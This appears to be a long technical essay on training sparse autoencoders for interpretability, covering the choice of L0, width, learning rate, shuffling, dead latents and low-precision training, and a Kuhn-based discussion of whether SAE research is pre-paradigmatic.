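In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct L0 and that most released SAEs have an L0 below it. When an SAE has too few active latents to represent every feature present, it can lower its error by putting parts of several features into one latent.

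Suppose two features are at right angles, each with strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. Feature 1 appears alone in 40% of tokens and with feature 2 in another 40%. A latent pointing exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. A latent pointing along a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 to 0.4 parts feature 2 has an error of 0.31 when feature 1 appears alone and 0.08 when both appear. The average error falls to 0.15, but the latent no longer represents a single feature.

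The researchers tested this on artificial activations with five features at right angles, two of them present on average. They made the first feature tend to occur with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents gained a negative component of it. In the same way, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

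A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. On the usual plot of L0 against error, the correct SAE would therefore look worse than one that mixes features. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 still learned the right features when L0 was lowered during training, whereas starting too low did lasting damage.

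The paper also proves that training moves away from the correct features if L0 is too low. The proof assumes an SAE without offsets, in which any two features that occur together, however rarely, favour positive mixing. It therefore doesn't explain the negative components, or a further experiment in which uncorrelated features did not mix. The offsets in the trained SAEs probably explain the difference, because they can absorb a feature's average strength and leave only correlations to cause mixing, but the proof doesn't cover SAEs with offsets.

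On a language model nobody knows the true L0, so the paper proposes a way to estimate it:

1. Train several SAEs of the same width on the same data, each with a different L0.
2. For each SAE, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions, ignore the signs, and average.
3. Plot this average against L0. Latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should jump when L0 becomes too low.
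4. Choose an L0 just above the jump, and check it with sparse probing if labelled data are available.

In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. The jump in similarity came just below an L0 of about 200 in sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Sparse probing also worked best near that L0. For the practitioner's layer 12, the paper suggests an L0 of 200 to 250.

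The procedure would cost around $5 for six SAEs of this width trained on 500 million tokens each, based on the SAEBench cost estimate and assuming that cost rises in proportion to width and tokens. But a low similarity doesn't prove that the features are correct. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average similarity of only about 0.017, so an SAE that had barely moved from its random start would also score well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, because some curves stay nearly flat over a wide range.

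A single L0 may not suit every latent. Some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on probing when L0 was high. The best L0 also depends on width. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6.

Other sources recommend a lower L0. *SAEBench* suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise between tests, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features linked to behaviour. These recommendations concern different models and widths, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test, since the best L0 on SAEBench varied by test.

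*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 study from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a k of 100 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. That is half the value suggested in *Sparse but Wrong*, even though the account name chanind-goodfire suggests that Chanin wrote both. For a practitioner with no special purpose, 100 is a defensible starting point, but a sweep that includes 200 is better justified than copying a released SAE with an L0 of 50.

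### Width and number of tokens

Anthropic and Gao et al. have published ways to fit scaling laws for width and training length, but a practitioner who trains one SAE rarely fits a new scaling law. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, makes its SAEs 16 times as wide as the activation and cites Gao et al. as precedent. But one of the main comparisons in Gao et al., on GPT-2 small, used 131,072 latents for 768 dimensions, which is about 171 times as wide.

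The other 2026 papers vary just as much. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses 8 times as many features as dimensions and trains on about 123 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses 32 times as many features as dimensions and about 200 million tokens. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* trains its baselines on 1 billion tokens.

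*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) is near the bottom of the range, with SAEs of 114,688 latents trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, about three tokens per latent. It also reports a learning rate that rises over 1,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 300 to 400 steps. If those figures are right, the learning rate never exceeded 40% of its intended value. The SAEs still reached an explained variance above 0.996, so a high score on that metric can be weak evidence that an SAE was trained well.

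Training time varies with the setup. Each SAE in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours on one H100, a high-end graphics card. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on the older A100 for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 80 GB of training text. A second SAE took 352 hours with the same expansion and text, on a model of similar size.

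A wider SAE or a longer training run may not improve the result the practitioner cares about. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, chanind-goodfire trained SAEs at 12 combinations of width and training length, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents and from 114 million to 909 million tokens. Their probing scores all fell between 0.775 and 0.792, too close together for the benchmark to distinguish. For probing at this layer, 32,768 latents and a few hundred million tokens look sufficient. Someone who wants to interpret the latents has a stronger reason to train for longer, because Ghosh and colleagues found that latents keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off.

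### Learning rate and batch size

A common learning rate for BatchTopK is 0.0003, which *Sparse but Wrong* and chanind-goodfire both use. McDougall and colleagues use 0.00007 for JumpReLU at every width from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The largest workable rate would fall eightfold across that range under Gao and colleagues' rule. A single low rate may be safe at every width, but it is unlikely to be the best for all of them.

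Settings can be reused in setups different from the ones they were chosen for. *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses 30,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.00005, a sparsity coefficient of 5 and a penalty that rises over 1,500 steps. All four settings match an example in the SAELens guide for an L1 SAE on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The example's learning rate and coefficient match Anthropic's April 2024 defaults for runs of 200,000 steps. The 2026 paper trains JumpReLU SAEs, so the values would need a new test even if they were right for their original purpose.

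Learning-rate schedules are equally unsettled. Stevens notes that Anthropic lowers the rate to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI doesn't lower it, and Google raises it over the first 1,000 steps. Stevens himself raises it linearly, then gradually lowers it to zero over the rest of the run.

Almost all setups use a batch of 4,096 activations. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 and found that, once they had tuned the other settings, training progressed about equally well per token with either size. Larger batches can make better use of many graphics cards, but they help little with only one.

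### Whether to shuffle

A language model produces activations in text order, and neighbouring tokens share a subject and often a style. Training libraries usually mix activations from many texts before forming batches. Mixing takes memory, so knowing how much it helps would be useful.

In a 2024 online discussion, Leo Gao and a researcher at Apollo Research disagreed about training without shuffling. Gao expected it to reach the same result if the learning rate and batch size were tuned, but guessed from preliminary experiments and intuition that it would be substantially less efficient. The Apollo researcher doubted that it would be much less efficient in Gao's own setup. Gao's team had used passages of 64 tokens, so a batch of 131,072 activations could hold 2,048 separate passages. The researcher thought that would be varied enough, and that even 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each might be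 enough.

Gao was 80% confident that 2,048 whole passages would still be substantially worse than 131,072 activations drawn at random, because similar activations make a batch behave like a smaller one. In an extreme case, a batch with 64 copies of every activation is no more informative than one a sixty-fourth of the size, but the trainer still has to process all of it. His team had seen no loss of efficiency between batches of 4,096 and 131,072, so he argued that the larger batch wasn't so big that it could lose variety without harm.

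The Apollo researcher conceded that neighbouring tokens might share more than expected, and that this overlap might grow with model size. Neither side offered a direct comparison. Conmy's three unshuffled runs did about as well as his others, which is some evidence for the Apollo researcher's view, but they were on a one-layer model. Shuffling is the safer choice mainly because the software already does it.

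### Starting weights and dead latents

Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder is one of the best-supported choices, since Gao and colleagues tested it directly. There is less evidence for any particular starting length of the decoder directions. McDougall and colleagues use 1, and chanind-goodfire uses 0.1.

Stevens describes a newer option from Anthropic and another researcher, Pierre Peigné, that starts each latent near a real activation. The trainer picks a random activation x, subtracts the mean μ and blends the result with a random vector r:

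w = p(x − μ) + (1 − p)r

Anthropic suggests p = 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for a related design that reads several layers at once. Stevens concludes that no value suits every case. He says the method works in practice but gives no measurements.

Most TopK-style recipes add the AuxK loss to prevent dead latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows how a practitioner can test the loss with a small sweep of its weight. The final SAE had 286 dead latents without AuxK and none with any of six weights from 1/256 to 1/4, and reconstruction hardly changed. Older methods are also still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resamples dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did.

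AuxK doesn't always work, however. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the same SAE setup left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation. When the SAE's offsets start at zero, a latent's first output has two parts:

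w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token. If μ is large, latents that point along it are active on everything and latents that point against it are active on nothing, before training has begun. The researchers measure the problem by γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 test inputs, they predict that the share of latents that never rise above zero is

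Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5, and approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK adds a further hurdle. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the corresponding formula predicts that 94% never reach the top 64 at γ = 5. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k.

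AuxK helps latents whose activations are positive but too small to make the top k. It doesn't help those whose pre-activations stay below zero, which recover only as the SAE's offset slowly approaches the data mean. At high γ, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean from the data beforehand cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

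Calculating the mean takes almost no compute, so practitioners may as well subtract it. Stevens advises against worrying about the mean because the SAE can learn it. This is often true for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

### Training with fewer bits

Memory limits how wide an SAE can be. Besides the weights, the graphics card has to hold the gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight. Storing these numbers with fewer than the usual 32 bits saves memory, but rounding can erase small updates. The SAELens guide warns that SAEs often train poorly with 16-bit numbers and says its developers aren't sure why.

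chanind-goodfire tested eleven precision recipes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, using BatchTopK for the main comparison and Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs for further checks. On 113 probing tasks, storing Adam's averages in 8 bits made no detectable difference, while 4 bits made scores slightly but reliably worse on both models.

A harsher test measured reconstruction of the first token in each text. These tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAEs had not seen them in training. The table gives the error on Gemma, divided by that of a full-precision SAE:

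| Weights | Adam's averages | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. A value of 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, which means that many small updates still add up. It uses no extra memory and adds about 1.6% to the time per step.

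The 16-bit results in the first two rows come from single runs, and the study used 32 bits for some sensitive calculations, which may be why it avoided the trouble SAELens describes. The large errors matter less to the many SAE users who ignore the first token anyway, but they show that a benchmark average can hide a serious fault.

With identical settings and an intended L0 of 100, a JumpReLU SAE ended at an L0 of 17 in full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages. The results differed because 8-bit rounding erased most updates to the thresholds. Keeping full precision for the thresholds alone largely fixed this, but this was tested in only one short run.

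With 262,144 latents, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages cut peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them saves more memory but takes longer. With both methods, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents fits on one 80 GB H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B, while full precision with recomputation allows half as many latents. At the measured speed, training the larger SAE on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. The study ran it for only 200 steps and measured quality only up to 524,288 latents, so it isn't known whether the extra latents would be any good.

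## Whether "pre-paradigmatic" is the right description

People who train SAEs in 2026 mostly start from the same few encoders and default settings. But they use many of those settings out of habit, and researchers disagree about how to judge the resulting SAEs. Whether this makes the field pre-paradigmatic depends on what Kuhn meant by a paradigm.

### Before and after a paradigm

Kuhn (1962), in *The Route to Normal Science*, describes how people studied light before Newton. Some thought that light consisted of particles coming from objects, some that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and some that the eye itself sent something out. Each school emphasized the facts that its own theory explained best, and patched the theory to cope with other facts or left them for later. Authors couldn't assume that their readers shared a basic theory or a standard set of methods,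 so each started from the foundations.

The study of electricity followed the same pattern in the early 18th century. Some experimenters thought attraction was basic and repulsion only a mechanical rebound, while others thought the two were equally basic. Those most interested in conduction thought of electricity as a fluid. Most of them read one another's work, so a field can lack a paradigm even when its members are in close contact.

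Several electricians who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. The next generation accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory largely because it explained the jar, although it never fully explained why two negatively charged objects repel each other. Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals and do what Kuhn calls normal science, studying a few phenomena in much more detail, often with special equipment.

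According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in the narrow sense is an exemplar, a piece of research that a whole community accepts as a model. Researchers get new puzzles from it, along with ways to solve them and a standard for judging solutions. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for all the theories, methods, instruments and values that a community shares. Anomalies are results that a paradigm can't explain. A crisis occurs when enough troublesome anomalies accumulate that researchers lose confidence in the paradigm.

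Kuhn was writing about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, as a Routledge guide to his book points out. SAE training is partly engineering, so his categories may not fit it exactly.

### Olah and Jermyn's argument

In their March 2024 note on qualitative research, Olah and Jermyn argued that interpretability researchers should be wary of relying on metrics. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

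1. Interpretability has no established paradigm. Researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all.
2. In a mature field, only a few hypotheses are serious candidates. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against one named rival, so they can choose a single number that should differ between the two theories.
3. Researchers without a paradigm don't know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics.
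4. A single number discards most of the data. Anscombe's quartet, a famous example from statistics, consists of four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted.
5. A researcher can therefore measure a metric very precisely and still learn nothing about the property it is supposed to represent.

Their example from SAE training was the tanh penalty. They concluded that looking directly at the data should be taken as seriously as measuring it. They trust an observation most when it shows structure too intricate to be noise or a product of the method, as the first drawings of cells seen through a microscope did.

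Single numbers discard data in mature fields too, so the argument depends mainly on the third step. The tanh episode fits the conclusion, but it doesn't show that a paradigm was missing. After Anthropic's team looked at the latents, it could measure the fault by counting those active on more than 10% of tokens. Later encoder papers report similar counts. Olah and Jermyn expect measurement to follow observation in this way as a field matures, just as biologists had to discover cells before they could count them.

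Inspecting latents can also be misleading. SAEs trained on networks with random weights also have latents that are easy to describe, so a striking latent may reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network learned. Olah and Jermyn give a similar warning about saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network. Some look highly structured only because the image itself is.

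Olah and Jermyn were discussing interpretability as a whole, as was Daniel Tan in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (July 2024). Nobody seems to have published the narrower claim that SAE training is pre-paradigmatic, so applying the word to it is an inference. It needs its own evidence, because researchers can disagree about a field's foundations and still all use one of its techniques in the same way.

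### Sharkey's objection

Lee Sharkey, whose interim report both 2023 teams followed, rejects the label for the whole field. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of the mind through networks of simple units). The inherited ideas are that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons.

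Interpretability methods have precedents in neuroscience. In 1959, neuroscientists were looking for the stimulus that most excites a neuron, and they have long disabled parts of the brain to see what changes. They have used sparse coding, the basis of SAEs, since the 1990s. Researchers in the two fields also value similar findings, such as a neuron in a human brain that responds to Jennifer Aniston and one in an artificial network that responds to Donald Trump.

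Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes smaller ones that he calls waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that individual neurons and their connections were interpretable. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this period. A new wave began in 2022, with superposition as the explanation for these neurons and sparse autoencoders as the remedy. Its anomalies included shrinkage, which gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders were meant to remove.

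Sparse autoencoder research in 2024 fits Kuhn's description of normal science well, in that researchers solved puzzles within a theory they didn't question. Those who proposed new encoders took for granted the goal of writing activations as a sparse sum of directions, and competed to reach it more efficiently.

Sharkey thinks that this wave has been in crisis since about the time Smith and colleagues published their negative results. Among the anomalies he lists are:

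- Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and nobody has a general way to find where one such feature ends and another begins.
- The theory doesn't explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small SAEs miss features, while the latents of large ones turn out not to be basic units.
- Splitting and absorption suggest that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
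- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers.

As a possible solution, Sharkey suggests parameter decomposition, which his own team is developing. It breaks the network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that are each meant to carry out one mechanism. The components must add up to the original weights. Sharkey expects this constraint to prevent splitting and absorption because it limits how finely the method can divide the network, whereas an SAE can always have more latents. He acknowledges that current versions are not robust or scalable enough to prove this. Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that the method sounded much like the existing approach applied to weights instead of activations. Sharkey answered that he had not called it a new paradigm.

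Readers also questioned whether mechanistic interpretability inherited its ideas from neuroscience. One with a background in neuroscience noted that many of the ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were closely mixed. Switching a part off to see what happens is also common to nearly every science, so it is weak evidence of a shared paradigm. Sharkey himself calls the choice of description subjective. He says mechanistic interpretability could validly count as pre-paradigmatic when viewed as part of machine learning, because it is still trying to establish agreed facts, concepts and practices there.

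The dispute is therefore partly about the word "pre-paradigmatic". One reader wanted to reserve it for areas with no satisfactory paradigm, and Tan suggested saying instead that the field lacks good paradigms. Shai asked whether the label should change what researchers do, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it should. Whatever the label, one can check how much of a paradigm SAE researchers share.

### Shared concepts

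SAE researchers largely share a vocabulary for the SAE itself. Terms such as L0, width and dead latent mean nearly the same thing in every paper, apart from details like how long a latent must be inactive to count as dead.

Researchers don't agree on what the latents should capture. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in 2022, and how to define one is still an open question. Tan argues that defining a feature through the model's representations is circular because, in the usual theory, those representations consist of features.

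He also describes a rival account, that SAEs simply cluster the data. If a world had three kinds of animal, each with its own combination of leg length and tail length, an SAE trained on data about them would probably learn one latent per kind. All three latents would be easy to label, but none would represent leg length or tail length, the two variables that generated the data. Someone who thinks of features as clusters would call this SAE a success, while someone who wants the underlying variables would call it a failure. This resembles the disagreements between Kuhn's early schools, which could accept the same observations and describe them differently.

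Tan still thinks superposition is essentially correct. He gave it three out of five for the evidence behind it, four for generality and five for how well other work can build on it. His main reservation was that researchers hadn't ruled out the leading alternatives.

### Shared methods

The methods look much more settled. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* observes that the basic design has changed relatively little over decades. Rajamanoharan and colleagues said the baseline in their gated SAE paper borrowed heavily from Bricken and colleagues. Later papers have borrowed from both, sometimes copying settings into setups where nobody had tested them. Unlike Kuhn's early students of light, SAE researchers don't start again from the foundations in every paper.

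The dispute over encoders is also fairly narrow. After Franklin's theory had won, electricians still disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two. Kuhn doesn't count this against the paradigm, because both sides kept using the same theory and soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish the two versions. The disagreement between gated and JumpReLU SAEs is similar in that both encoders can represent the same functions, but experiments can still compare how well each one trains.

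### Shared standards of success

For much of 2024, nearly every sparse autoencoder paper plotted reconstruction against L0, which looked like a common standard. Shared benchmarks have since added other metrics, but researchers haven't agreed on which matters most. In its study of numerical precision, Goodfire calls SAEBench's probing test "the standard evaluation the field uses", but the study also found that this test had missed large errors on the first token of each text.

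Researchers also disagree about what a result means. Sam Marks accepted that experiments with sparse probes were valuable, but he denied that they test whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or decompose activations completely. He thought they test whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He expected that probes on even a perfect SAE might not work much better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. If he is right, a perfect SAE could fail a test that other researchers use to decide whether SAEs are worth pursuing.

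A broader version of this dispute concerns interpretability in general. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the proposal to measure progress by empirical results on safety-relevant tasks. One objection it raises is that interpretability methods would then have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore the model's internals. The research that survived would be whatever won that competition, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

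Work on artificial data shows how much difference an agreed standard makes. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the true features were known and there was a score to raise, which made the work routine enough for the researcher to write a task file and run Claude on it in a loop. But a reader pointed out that the latents were now active at almost exactly the right times, while their decoder directions were still some way from the true ones. Even when the right answers are known, someone has to decide whether accurate activations or accurate directions matter more.

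### Shared exemplary results

The best candidate for an exemplar is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023). It raised puzzles that occupied researchers for years, including how to keep latents alive and how to scale up, and its setup was the starting point for solving them. It lacked the third feature of an exemplar, a standard for judging solutions, because its team didn't find a reliable metric and relied partly on reading latents by eye.

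The paper also had no result comparable to Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, a device that had puzzled everyone in the field, including supporters of other theories. SAE researchers have found many interpretable latents, but they have rarely solved a problem that mattered to people who didn't already use SAEs and that other methods couldn't solve equally well.

Makelov and colleagues already referred to "the SAE paradigm" in 2024. They described its aim as breaking activations down completely into meaningful features, which is more ambitious than finding directions for individual concepts. No SAE has achieved this on a language model, so researchers share a goal but have no agreed example of success.

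Kuhn also associates textbooks with a paradigm, and SAEs have begun to appear in them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, has a chapter on superposition and SAEs with a list of learning goals. Kuhn describes textbooks as presenting accepted theory and its successful applications, but this chapter is more cautious. It introduces SAEs as a way to find "candidate feature coordinates" and teaches students to test them by intervening on the network.

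### Crisis or no paradigm yet

SAE researchers therefore share methods and a technical vocabulary, but they don't agree on how to define their target or judge success. Sharkey's view that researchers had a standard and lost confidence in it can explain this, and so can Olah and Jermyn's view that they never had one they could trust.

Writing from well before the crisis that Sharkey describes supports Olah and Jermyn's view. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy used L0 and loss recovered but warned that they might not capture interpretability or usefulness. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic's team acknowledged that it had no gold-standard way to assess an SAE, and treated the training loss as a useful proxy. A crisis in Kuhn's sense involves a loss of confidence, and these researchers had limited confidence from the beginning.

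Sharkey could reply that what researchers did matters more than their caveats, since they kept competing on the same plot for most of the year. That is a fair point about the methods, which guided something close to normal science. But "pre-paradigmatic" seems the more accurate description of the standard of success.

### What better practice could fix

Some of the field's disagreements persist because nobody has properly run an experiment that both teams would accept as decisive. These disagreements reflect a lack of rigour rather than the lack of a paradigm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the harder case, in which researchers agree on the data and the statistics but interpret the result differently because they hold different theories.

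| Disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK has a lower error at a given L0 | Equal tuning, several seeds and the same choice of tokens to score |
| Whether shuffling activations saves training time | Well-tuned runs with and without it |
| Which parts of Anthropic's January 2025 recipe reduce error | A factorial experiment |
| Whether three latents or seven should represent the days of the week | An agreed definition of a feature |
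| Whether a weak sparse probe counts against an SAE | Agreement on what a good SAE should make possible |
| Whether a good SAE should have the same latents in every run | Agreement on whether a model has one correct set of features |

The items in the top half of the table need no new theory. For example, the dispute over shuffling in the comments on *A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research* was already about a measurable loss of efficiency.

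The conflicting rankings of 2024 also belong mostly in the top half. Unlike rival schools, the teams shared nearly all their assumptions, and uneven tuning and different measures could explain much of the conflict. By contrast, careful tuning could not have settled the dispute over whether light came out of the eye or went into it.

Even a rigorous comparison depends partly on the choice of standard, though. To compare methods fairly, a team has to tune each one, and it must choose a measure to tune for. The learning rate that gives the lowest reconstruction error may not give the most interpretable latents, so two careful teams could still rank the same encoders differently by tuning for different measures.

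More seeds and larger test sets are also of limited help when SAEBench's tests rank a group of SAEs differently. They can show whether the disagreement is only noise, but if it isn't, they don't help researchers decide which test to trust.

### What a wrong theory can leave behind

SAE research might produce lasting results even if its theory turns out to be wrong. Tom Henighan made this case in Anthropic's April 2024 notes, using the history of caloric, a supposed massless fluid that repelled itself and made whatever contained it hotter. Because the fluid would spread out from where it was crowded, the theory explained why heat flows from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot relied on it in 1824 when he analysed steam engines, and his work led towards the second law of thermodynamics. Henighan argued that the superposition hypothesis could be similarly useful,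 even if someone later disproves it.

Carnot's result is an example of such survival. He thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which passed through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill wheel. He concluded that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold sides. In modern terms, an ideal engine that takes in 100 joules of heat at 400 kelvin and releases heat at 300 kelvin can do 25 joules of work. Only 75 joules reach the cold side, so Carnot was wrong about the fluid. But his conclusion about efficiency is still correct, and engineers can check it by measuring temperatures and work, without believing in caloric.

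Some SAE results could survive in this way. Smith and colleagues used an SAE to find that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions, which anyone could confirm by reading the requests. In the same set of notes as Henighan's essay, Jack Lindsey reported preliminary experiments in which he set a latent's activation to zero or doubled it, then measured how much worse the language model's predictions became. The predictions depended on these values significantly more than chance would explain. That finding would stand even if the latents didn't correspond to the model's own features.

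Labels for latents are more vulnerable to a change of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that a new theory has to keep nearly all of the old one's ability to solve quantitative problems, but may lose some of its explanations. SAE research has plenty of quantitative results, but many of them are about SAEs rather than the models being studied. For instance, Gao and colleagues' scaling formula would survive as a fact about how well sparse sums compress GPT-4's activations, but a claim that a certain latent is the model's concept of deception might not survive.

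The study of heat was also further along in Carnot's time than SAE research is now. Kuhn places the pre-paradigm period in the study of heat before the 18th-century chemist Joseph Black. By Carnot's time, researchers agreed on how to measure temperature and could tell when a prediction about heat had succeeded. SAE researchers have no comparable instrument for measuring features.

Caloric was also chosen as an example because something good came of it. Other wrong theories led people to overlook evidence. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that bits of chaff, once attracted to a rubbed glass rod, bounce off again. Observers thought the bounce was mechanical, so they left out what later proved to be electrical repulsion. Faint latent activations may be a similar case in SAE research. They looked like noise to Riggs and Brinkmann, but deleting them made the language model's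 predictions worse.

Even so, a definite theory has an advantage over none. The people who invented the Leyden jar thought electricity was a fluid and were looking for a way to bottle it. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found the jar, and he quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". But a wrong theory helps in this way only if researchers can discover the error, and Henighan expected that designing experiments to do so would be a central challenge.

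Tan sees a particular difficulty with the idea that models represent features as directions. Researchers who look for a concept's direction and don't find one can blame the dataset or the model they chose, or decide that the concept was never one of the model's features.
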